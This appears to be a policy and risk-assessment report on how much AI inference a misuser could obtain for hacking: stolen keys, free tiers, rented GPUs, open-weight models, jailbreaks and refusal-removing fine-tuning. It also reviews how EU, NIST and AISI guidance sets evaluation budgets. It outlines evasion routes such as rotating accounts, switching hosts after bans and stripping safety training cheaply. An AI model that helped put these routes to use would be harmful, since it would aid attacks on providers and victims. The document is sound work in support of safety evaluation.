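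A small company can lose a lot too if nothing caps its spending. According to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*, the Mexican company normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. Somebody used its key to spend $82,314 in two days, nearly three times the richer novice's entire budget. The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers, so it's less reliable than an investigator's report. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* explains that Google Cloud customers could set budget alerts, which notify them when spending reaches a chosen amount. A hard cap limits the loss even if nobody reads the alert in time. On Anthropic's Start tier, a thief could take no more than $500 of inference a month.

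Stolen access doesn't seem scarce. Techzine also reports that Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found 2,863 active Google keys on the public internet that could be used to run Gemini. Many of the keys' owners had created them for other services, such as Google Maps, and may not have known they also gave access to AI models. Google says it now detects and blocks leaked keys. In some incidents that Google's investigators handled, the attackers turned on AI services that the victim had switched off, so even a company that doesn't use AI can end up paying for a misuser's inference.

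A misuser who can't steal a key can buy access from a reseller such as Jet Night, which charged about $60 a month for a supposedly unlimited plan. Help Net Security puts a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. Once the buyer has paid, further attempts cost nothing. But Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled their keys, and an outage could make a long agent run fail partway through. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* says that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. A stolen account could still be a bargain if it comes with thousands of dollars' worth of inference.

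The published losses are probably not typical, because investigators are more likely to hear about a bill of $1 million than one of $300. Most of the thieves also seem to have wanted money from resale rather than help with an attack. A misuser who needs only 20 runs on Astra would add $1,720 to the victim's bill, which a company that spends $50,000 a month on AI might not notice for weeks. The daily losses show how much inference a stolen account can provide, but they don't reliably indicate how long a careful thief would keep access.

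### Free allowances

Many providers give away some inference to attract customers. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied software that breaks providers' conditions by turning this free access into an API for other programs. They found 513 such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, drawing on 64 AI services. Of those services, 51 had a permanent free tier, 24 offered a trial and 18 gave promotional credit, and some offered more than one of these. Slightly over half of the projects used free access to at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT.

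The practice seems to be growing quickly. People created 93% of the projects in 2026, including 84 in October compared with 41 in July. That growth may be overstated, because many projects copied code from each other and users may have deleted older ones before the researchers looked. The projects also attracted little interest, with a median of one star (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"). Hou and colleagues studied the software, not its traffic, so they could not say how much inference people obtained this way or what it cost the providers.

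Free allowances vary too much to assume a single figure. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists several that providers offer through their own APIs, which Hou and colleagues left out of their study. SambaNova allowed 200,000 tokens a day, so a 50-million-token run would take 250 days. Cerebras allowed about 1 million a day on most of its free models, so the same run would take about 50 days. Mistral allowed 1 billion a month to anyone with a verified phone number, enough for 20 such runs, as many as $500 buys on Opus 5.5. But the free Cerebras models that Intezer names are open-weight and much weaker than Opus 5.5 or Astra, so runs on them would be less likely to succeed.

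A misuser can multiply a free allowance by opening more accounts. Fifty accounts with 1 million free tokens a day each would provide one 50-million-token run a day, if the software could switch accounts mid-run. About 19% of the routes to free inference that Hou and colleagues traced included a way to choose or rotate accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. Hou and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the payment company Stripe suspected this kind of abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies.

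## What limits inference once the weights can be downloaded?

A misuser who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need a free allowance or a stolen key, because they don't have to buy tokens from a provider. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer that publishes weights can no longer check who uses the model, watch for misuse or enforce a usage policy. The developer can't recall the model either. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month, in the same way, because existing copies would keep working.

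Some of these controls survive in a weaker form if the misuser pays another company to run the model.

| Control | Open weights hosted by others | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and spend caps | each host sets its own | none |
| Account verification | up to each host | only by a company that rents out hardware |
| Bans | by one host at a time | only from rented hardware |
| Logs of requests | the host may keep them | only the user's own |
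| Recall | a host can stop offering the model | impossible for existing copies |

Hardware, money, time and skill still limit someone who runs the model alone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) says that people who host a model themselves can generate tokens as needed, depending on their infrastructure. Inference on open weights is therefore "effectively unbounded" only in the sense that no provider sets a ceiling. A GPU still produces a finite number of tokens per second, and somebody has to pay for every hour it runs.

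### Fitting a large model into memory

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, would be an obvious choice for a hacker in late 2026. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that it ranked first among open models on Epoch's cyber capability index that October. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

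The GPUs must have enough memory between them to hold the whole model. A rule of thumb from Solaiman and colleagues is

memory in gigabytes ≈ 1.2 × N × b

N is the number of parameters in billions and b is the number of bytes used to store each one. The extra 20% is working space. At 8 bits per parameter, b is 1. Compressing each parameter from there to 4 bits halves the memory needed but sometimes lowers quality.

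Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to DeepInfra's *GLM-5 API Benchmarks* (2026). The table assumes that later versions are about as large. The table also includes Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The last three columns give the minimum number of GPUs of each size.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory | 80 GB each (Nvidia H100) | 141 GB each (H200) | 288 GB each (GB300) |
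|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 8 | 893 GB | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 4 | 446 GB | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,680 GB | 21 | 12 | 6 |

A server usually holds eight GPUs, so one server with H200s or anything newer can run GLM-5. Agents with a long record of earlier steps need more memory than the rule allows. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H200 at about $32,000, or $256,000 for eight, excluding the rest of the server. Few lone misusers could afford to buy that hardware, but they could rent it by the hour.

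### What a rented server produces

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of how fast real hardware runs open models. Tom's Hardware says the benchmark is meant to be as neutral as possible and close to real use. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* reports results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On a workload that imitates coding agents, with the model compressed to 4 bits, each AMD MI355X GPU processed 10,382 tokens a second, counting both input and output, while each user received 50 tokens a second.

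SemiAnalysis puts the cost at 4 cents per million tokens, which works out at about $1.50 per GPU-hour. That is a rate for the largest cloud companies, and a private customer would pay more. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, estimated that 8 hours on an H100 cost just under $36 at Amazon's prices, or nearly $4.50 an hour. The calculations below assume that a misuser pays $4.50 for an MI355X too. The cost per million tokens is then

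price per GPU-hour / (0.0036 × r × u)

where r is the number of tokens per second from each GPU and u is the share of that capacity in use. At full use, this comes to 12 cents. Eight GPUs would process 215 billion tokens in 30 days, for $25,920.

A single agent can't use all of the server's capacity. The 50-million-token run priced earlier includes 500,000 tokens of output, which take about 2.8 hours to write at 50 tokens a second. The whole run therefore averages 5,000 tokens a second, or 6% of what the server can process. The rest is unused unless other agents are running.

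| Agents running at once | Share of capacity used | Tokens in 30 days | Cost per million tokens | Cost of a 50-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | about 100% | 215 billion | $0.12 | $6 |
| 4 | 24% | 52 billion | $0.50 | $25 |
| 1 | 6% | 13 billion | $2.00 | $100 |

If only one agent uses the rented server, a run costs more than the $86 estimated for GPT-6 Astra. If 17 agents share it, each run costs about a quarter of the $24.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. The misuser doesn't have to rent the server for a month to get the lower price, since 17 agents can finish 17 runs in under three hours for about $100 in total. This favors misusers who want many independent attempts, because one long attack can't keep the hardware busy.

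These costs could be several times too high or too low. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on MI355X* gives only 967 tokens a second per GPU for the 8-bit version of GLM-5 on a chat workload with little text to reuse, which would raise the price at full use to $1.29 per million tokens. But SemiAnalysis also reports 34,534 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 on Nvidia's B300, the fastest GPU in its ranking for that model. If that is also the rate per GPU on agent work, a run on a full server would cost less than $2 at the same rent.

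A lightly loaded server can also answer each agent faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes specialised software that produced up to 500 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5 on a server with B200 GPUs. At that speed, a lone agent could write all its output in 17 minutes, and the run would cost about $10, plus rent for the time spent waiting for commands to finish. But serving each user faster usually reduces the server's total output. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reproduces InferenceX figures for Kimi K3 on a B300, where raising each user's speed from 50 to 200 tokens a second cuts total output per GPU from 6,083 tokens a second to 2,027. At the higher speed, a misuser gets about a third as much inference for the same rent.

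### How much is "unbounded"?

The next table assumes that the misuser keeps every GPU fully occupied with GLM-5.2 agents at $4.50 an hour. It uses the novice budgets from the two safety cases discussed earlier and Brown's figure for a state.

| Money | GPU-hours | 50-million-token runs | GPUs needed to finish within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 222 | 166 | 8, for 28 hours |
| $30,000 | 6,667 | about 5,000 | 40 |
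| $10 million | 2.2 million | about 1.7 million | about 13,000 |

The poorer novice is limited by budget. If each run has a 0.1% chance of success, 166 runs give a 15% chance of at least one success. The richer novice would have a chance of over 99%, and would probably run out of suitable targets or time to check the results before a larger budget made much difference.

A state would have enough money but might struggle to find 13,000 GPUs for a week. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of inference capacity, so hardware could become harder to rent even if its listed price stays the same. The state could do the same work with about 250 GPUs over a year, but that would be too slow if it wanted to attack before its targets installed a security update.

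### A small model on a home computer

A misuser with a modern gaming PC may not need to rent hardware. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, has 31 billion parameters and needs about 19 GB of memory when quantized to 4 bits. It fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB.

The card's memory speed sets an approximate ceiling on how fast it can produce output. The card has to read all the weights, about 15.5 GB, to write each token for a single agent. It can read roughly 1,800 GB a second, so ordinary software could produce at most about 116 tokens a second. Suppose it manages 50 in practice, the card costs $3,000 and lasts three years, and the computer draws 600 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table counts only output tokens and ignores the time spent reading new input.

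| Use | Output tokens in 30 days | Runs with 500,000 output tokens | Monthly cost | Cost per million output tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the clock | 130 million | 259 | $148 | $1.14 | $0.57 |
| 10% of the time | 13 million | 26 | $90 | $6.93 | $3.47 |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models at home, where cloud companies cannot monitor them. These programs also reduce the skill the user needs, though setting up a server for a model the size of GLM-5 still takes some expertise.

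The card's memory may be too small for the long record in the 50-million-token example, so the agent would have to condense its history more often. But the main drawback is that small models level off with many tasks unsolved, as they did on Terminal-Bench. That drawback shrinks over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year or less.

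### Paying someone else to host the model

For small amounts of use, a host is often cheaper than a rented server because it can fill its GPUs with other customers' requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that a 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2 costs $46 at Z.ai's advertised price, so a run half as long would cost about $23. To pay less than that on the rented server, a misuser would need about five agents working at once, at the slower speed of 50 tokens a second. The misuser also doesn't have to set up a server when using a host.

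Some hosted models are far cheaper still. AISI puts a 100-million-token run at $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At DeepSeek's price, $1,000 buys nearly 1,700 runs of 50 million tokens. AISI estimated both costs from the developers' list prices but used other hosts for its tests, so its actual costs may have differed.

Other companies can sell access to the same open model. Plushcap's *GLM-5.1 API Benchmarks* summarises a DeepInfra blog post comparing ten hosts of GLM-5.1. In that comparison, average prices range from $0.74 to $1.70 per million tokens, and speeds differ by a factor of up to 5.2. GMI Cloud, which itself sells GPU capacity, lists Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius and CoreWeave among the hosts.

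Each host can cap an account, filter its requests or close it, but the misuser can then take the same agent to another host. If ten hosts each banned the misuser after $200 of use, the misuser would still get $2,000 of inference. Hosts could prevent this by sharing the identities of banned customers, but a misuser who rents hardware directly would avoid those checks too. The new host may also serve a slower or more heavily compressed version of the model.

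### Who checks the people who rent hardware?

Solaiman and colleagues note that anyone who hosts a model on rented hardware still needs an account with a cloud provider. The provider can therefore ask who the customer is. American companies may not serve people on US sanctions lists, which gives them a reason to screen names, but this duty is much weaker than a requirement to verify every customer's identity.

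In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models with potential for malicious use. By mid-2025 it had not put the rule into force. The reporting duty covered only training, so providers would not have had to report a customer who rented a server to run a finished model. Without a binding rule in every country where a misuser could rent GPUs, an assessor shouldn't count on identity checks.

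Even a provider that verifies its customers usually doesn't read their models' output. It sees a customer using eight GPUs, as thousands of legitimate customers do. It could close the account if a victim complained, but the misuser could copy the same weights to another cloud. A misuser who hijacked a company's account could also rent GPUs at the company's expense, as the LLMjackers run up bills for closed models.

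Gomes argues that governments should put controls into the hardware, for instance by having chips prove what kind of work they are doing and limiting how much computing unverified work can use. This could restore a limit on inference after a developer has published the weights. But chips already in use lack these features, and smugglers can evade controls on hardware. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. He also warns that restricting open models without providing a supervised alternative may push people towards unsupervised informal and offshore services.

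### Spending the budget on changing the model

A misuser who has the weights can spend part of the budget making the model more useful. The cheapest change is removing its refusals. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten carefully designed training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the weakness also affects closed models whose developers let customers train them further. But with open weights, no provider can inspect the training data.

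Many misusers won't have to do the training themselves. Casper and colleagues report that other people have already trained versions of thousands of open text models to ignore their safeguards. Other misusers may not need a modified model. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but a few more attempts got past the refusals. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2.

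Adding an ability that the model lacks is harder. Casper and colleagues describe research in which leaving dangerous biology out of the training data significantly reduced what the model knew about it. An attempt to filter the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can do is make that training expensive. It is unclear whether a developer could remove dangerous knowledge about hacking without also removing what defenders need.

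Wei and colleagues measured how much a small budget can improve a hacking agent. They gave a simulated attacker 8 hours on one H100 GPU, an open model called Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and no outside help. The attacker could use the budget in five ways:

- run the agent again on the same task
- let it take more steps in each run
- have the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- train the model on its own successful attempts
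- have the model redesign the agent's workflow

The tests were 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% of them with one attempt at each. Within the 8-hour budget, the best method raised that score to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

That method, rewriting the instructions, needs no access to the weights, so an API customer could use it too. The improved score also counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the baseline allows only one attempt, so part of the gain comes from retrying. The result is therefore strong evidence that evaluators should allow retries and prompt changes, but weaker evidence of what a misuser gains from having the weights.

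Wei and colleagues trained the model on just 33 of its own successful runs, and it then did better on tasks it had not seen. More training on the same runs made its attempts less varied, so making many attempts helped less. Wei and colleagues also found that, within small budgets, methods applied during an attack posed more risk than preparing a better agent in advance.

For a longer campaign, the cost of training can pay for itself. Suppose training costs F dollars, a run costs c, and training raises the chance of success per run from p to q. The training lowers the cost per success once the misuser makes more than

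F / (c × (q/p − 1))

runs. If training costs $1,000 and raises the chance from 1% to 1.5%, and each run costs $23, the misuser needs 87 runs to recover the cost. A novice who plans only 20 runs would do better to spend the money on more attempts. These figures are invented, and training a model the size of GLM-5.2 would cost much more than training the 32-billion-parameter model in the experiment.

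### Can a larger budget make up for a weaker model?

The best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, which offsets some of the advantage of cheap and unsupervised inference. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January, open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capabilities.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking and estimated that they trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. On simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those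 tests.

These estimates may be too small. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October to use mostly private tests, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 and GLM-5.3 32. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights only later, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

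In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. An assessor who uses AISI's lower figure of four months therefore assumes a somewhat stronger open model than Epoch's newer measurement suggests, at least for short tasks.

A weaker model with cheaper runs can still cost less per success. If an Astra run costs $86 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $1,720. A hosted run of GLM-5.2 at $23 would cost less per success if it succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. On a full rented server, at $6 a run, that threshold would fall to 0.35%.

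A larger token budget can also make up for several months of progress. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. Rerunning its failures with 10 million tokens raised this to 10.5 hours. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the 5.7-month gap it measured between the open GLM-5 and the closed frontier. This comparison favors the larger budget, because the rerun also gave the model another chance at the tasks it had failed.

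If GLM-5 gained as much from a larger inference budget, it could score higher than a newer closed model had scored in an evaluation with a smaller budget. The closed model would also improve with the larger budget, so GLM-5 would not necessarily catch up if both had it. A developer that compares its new model with open ones should therefore test each with the amount of inference a misuser could afford on it.

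AISI's results on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network attack, suggest where this fails. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though each run could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Better agent software might help with the second problem, but there is no sign that simply doubling the token limit would.

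Cheap inference has worked much better when someone else has already found the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The published fix shows attackers where to look, and they can test an exploit on their own copy of Firefox as often as they like. A novice with $1,000 could afford about one such exploit, if they knew how to direct the agent.

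Many real targets don't let an attacker retry freely. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks that the attacker can reset, such as analysing a program on their own machine, from those where each attempt changes the target. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a company that notices one break-in may block the next. Against a single well-defended network, the chance of success on the first attempt matters most, and a misuser with a weaker model can't make up for it by buying a thousand more attempts, unless they are willing to spread them across a thousand similar companies.

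### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use the model much like a downloaded open one, without the provider's caps, monitoring or bans. They also don't have to wait months for an open model to catch up. An assessment that relies on open models lagging behind closed ones therefore doesn't cover theft.

The thief still needs software that can run the model and enough GPUs to hold it. Developers of closed models rarely publish model sizes, so outsiders can't do the memory calculation above for Astra or Opus 5.5. Each model's developer can do it, and could work out the smallest server that would run the model and how many tokens per dollar that server would produce.

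Stealing weights from a well-protected developer would probably take a capable organisation, which could also afford the hardware to run them. A group that spends millions of dollars on stealing a model is unlikely to run out of money after 20 attempts with it. If the thief then sold or published the weights, people with $1,000 could use them too, and the developer could not recall them.

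## What budgets do current assessments assume?

If thieves publish a stolen model, its developer needs to know what people with $1,000 could do with it. How well the developer can judge this depends on how much inference its evaluators allowed before the release, and on whether they considered people with that budget. Official guidance in the EU, the US and the UK tells developers to consider a misuser's resources, but its main passages on testing let developers choose the amount to assume.

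### The EU's rule on matching misusers

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), although this is not conclusive proof. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only a limited number of developers.

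Appendix 3.2 covers model elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. At a minimum, signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The first suitable technique it lists is adapting test-time compute, the computing power used in inference.

On a plain reading, this rule covers inference budgets. If the relevant misuser could afford 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who allows only one hasn't matched them. But a developer could also take "elicitation capabilities" to mean skill, such as writing good prompts or building agent software, and Appendix 3 gives no figure in tokens or money to settle this. The developer also chooses the misuser, because it writes the risk scenario. One company could pick a novice with $1,000 and another a novice with $30,000, and both could claim to follow the rule.

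Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that take account of the model's "release and distribution strategy", and its examples include limiting API access to vetted users and holding back the weights at first. The Code's introduction adds that an assessment should include "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as a developer can reasonably foresee them. Together, these passages imply that a model with downloadable weights may need a larger test budget, but Appendix 3 doesn't state this, so developers have to infer it.

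Release mode more clearly affects a shortcut that the Code allows. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks or have any known difference that could materially increase the risk. Appendix 1 lists release strategy among the sources of risk, along with computing power and the ability to run many copies at once. A company that first sold a model through its API and later published the weights would therefore struggle to use the shortcut, even though both versions would get the same benchmark scores.

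Before putting a model on the market, signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on how they elicited the model's capabilities and what resources their evaluators had. The AI Office may therefore know test budgets that the public doesn't. In the report, signatories must also justify their view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification assumes a novice with $1,000, a tenfold fall in the price of a run is an obvious condition to list.

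The Code does give a budget for non-state attackers, which its glossary describes as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. But this definition covers attackers trying to steal the model, and an assessor shouldn't use the figure as an inference budget in a misuse assessment. If each professional cost €10,000 a month (an invented figure), six months of pay would take €600,000. The remaining €400,000 would buy over 4,600 runs on GPT-6 Astra at the earlier estimate of $86 each, even if a euro were worth only a dollar. That is far more than either novice could afford and far less than a state could.

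### Allowing for the gap

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) deals more directly with evaluators who have fewer resources than misusers. It is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. If a misuser could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the guidelines advise developers to "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results".

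When a developer hires a red team to attack its safeguards, NIST recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant misuser. If the team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it more resources or more access to the model, or by splitting the task into easier parts. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety between measured and actual risk, partly because misusers may have more time and resources than a red team.

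NIST's advice on margins doesn't include a formula for their size. One way to estimate a margin is to extend a curve like AISI's hypothetical one from the first section, which rises by a little over 5 percentage points with each doubling of tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would add about 16 points for a misuser who could afford 80 million, which is three doublings. A developer that had tested at only one budget would have no curve to extend and would have to guess the margin.

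NIST's guidance is more explicit about release mode than the EU's testing rule. NIST recommends that developers consider every level of access a misuser might have, from a limited API to the model's code and parameters, and find the lowest one at which the red team reaches its goal. If the team succeeds only with the weights, the developer has a good reason not to publish them, but keeping them private won't be enough if the team succeeds through an ordinary API account. NIST also asks whether a planned release would change how many people can reach the model, which matters because 1,000 novices who buy ten attempts each have 10,000 in total.

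The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, lists them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and then decides whether this is sufficient. In the first step, AISI recommends naming "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made". An inference budget is one such assumption, but AISI's post doesn't mention it.

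*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), is more specific. It distinguishes between misusers' technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. It also cites research in which elicitation techniques improved models about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Some of the techniques AISI lists simply use more inference, such as generating many answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticise one another.

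The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* then helped fill in the missing number by presenting a worked example, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. The safety case assumes a novice who has less than $30,000 and benefits from no more than three answers a day. These assumptions are specific enough for a critic to challenge, unlike those in most guidance.

NIST's draft, the EU Code and AISI's principles all date from before the end of 2025, when extra inference began to improve results in hacking tests. That may explain why they treat extra inference as one technique among many.

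### What developers report

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compares the practice of eight developers with Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The models covered include OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The practices it counts as adapting inference include flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

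If an evaluator says only that its token limit was flexible, readers know that it was willing to raise the cap for harder tasks, but not where it finally stopped. Without that number, nobody can compare the test with a misuser's budget. McFadyen and colleagues found the same gap in most of the benchmark results they reviewed.

Pass@5 is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, pass@5 is just under 10%. At $24.70 a run, the earlier estimate for a Claude Opus 5.5 hacking agent, five attempts require a budget of about $124. The novice with $1,000 could make 40 attempts and would have a 55% chance of at least one success.

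The amount a misuser can spend is a poor guide to how many attempts a biology assessment should allow. Five answers of 2,000 tokens cost 20 cents at Opus 5.5's output price, and $1,000 would buy 25,000 such answers. A novice wouldn't have time to read them all, let alone test them in a laboratory. Pass@5 could overstate the danger from a novice who can't tell which of the five answers is good, and understate the danger from someone who can test fifty in a laboratory. If evaluators explained in the system card why they chose five, readers could judge which error is more likely.

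### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

OpenAI designed an assessment specifically for downloadable weights before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious users could strengthen the models' harmful capabilities, so a rigorous assessment has to test the changes they could feasibly make. Among other things, OpenAI asked whether an adversary could train gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

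To answer them, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The model could browse the web during this training. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges.

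The strengthened model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both fields. gpt-oss might slightly extend what open models could do in biology, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it didn't substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

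The assumed adversary is very strong at training, because OpenAI trained the model with what it calls its "field-leading training stack", which few misusers could match. If the model stayed below High even then, a novice with a rented GPU was unlikely to push it higher by training alone. This test is a much better basis for an open release than testing the model as published, with its easily removed refusals in place.

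But training and inference have separate budgets. Training raises what a model can do with a given amount of inference, while the inference budget limits how much inference a misuser can run. An assessment that makes a strong assumption about training therefore still needs one about how many attempts the misuser makes afterwards and how long each lasts. The inference assumption mattered less for gpt-oss in August 2025 than it would for a model released now. The same study of GLM-5.3 would need both hostile training and a large token allowance.

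The comparison between gpt-oss and o3 is more sensitive to the inference budget than the comparison between gpt-oss and other open models. A misuser could run gpt-oss without the limits and monitoring that OpenAI applies to o3, so a lower score per attempt doesn't guarantee fewer successes. A misuser can run any open model freely, so a larger budget helps with both models in that comparison. Their ranking could still change if one is much cheaper to run or gains more from extra tokens.

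Comparing a new model only with existing open ones can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If ten releases in a row each added slightly to the danger, every developer could truthfully report that its own model changed little. OpenAI's first question avoids this problem because the High level doesn't change when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

### Open models since gpt-oss

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* accounts for both state and non-state actors in its threat scenarios. On the estimates used so far, these could include a novice with $1,000 and a state that spends $10 million, so an assessor would need to assign a budget to each scenario before choosing how long to run a test.

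Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks to test GLM-5.3, which limited their time but not necessarily their inference. A partner with one eight-GPU server could process about 100 billion tokens in two weeks at the speed that SemiAnalysis measured for GLM-5.2 on agent work, and one with ten servers could process ten times as many. Readers of the results would need the token count as well as the number of days.

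AISI, an outside assessor, did state a budget for the earlier GLM-5.2 of 100 million tokens per attempt, which it estimated would cost $46. Even the poorer novice could afford 21 such attempts, so the budget was well within an ordinary misuser's reach.

The table compares the official guidance with the two worked assessments.

| Document | Figure for the misuser's budget | Link to the misuser's means | Link to release mode |
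|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | not stated | evaluators must match relevant misusers | not stated there, though safeguards must suit the release strategy |
| NIST draft, practices on evaluation and red-teaming | not stated | developers should allow for any gap in resources | developers should consider access from a limited API to full parameters |
| AISI's post on safeguard principles | not stated | developers should name threat actors and assumptions | not stated |
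| Safety case by Clymer and colleagues | under $30,000 in total and three useful answers a day | assumes a novice, with experts judging how many answers help | covers a model that the developer hosts |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss assessment | training described by quality (OpenAI's own tools), not by price | assumes far better training than most misusers could manage | designed for downloadable weights |

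### The evaluator's money and the misuser's

Some published limits reflect what the researchers could afford. *Beyond Success Rate*, which compares offensive and defensive security agents, put a dollar cap on every run "to manage overall costs". Most successful runs finished well below the cap, which suggests that it wasn't very restrictive. Still, some runs that reached the cap might have succeeded with a higher one.

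Cost more visibly limited the experiments in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which studies how well agents exploit software vulnerabilities over long runs. In one setting, an average run cost $2.82 with DeepSeek's model and $14.56 with Xiaomi's MiMo. Because MiMo cost more, the researchers compared only three agent methods on it and ran part of that comparison only once. Excluding some additional runs, the experiments cost $4,734 in total, less than a sixth of the richer novice's budget. That novice could buy about 2,000 MiMo runs at the average price.

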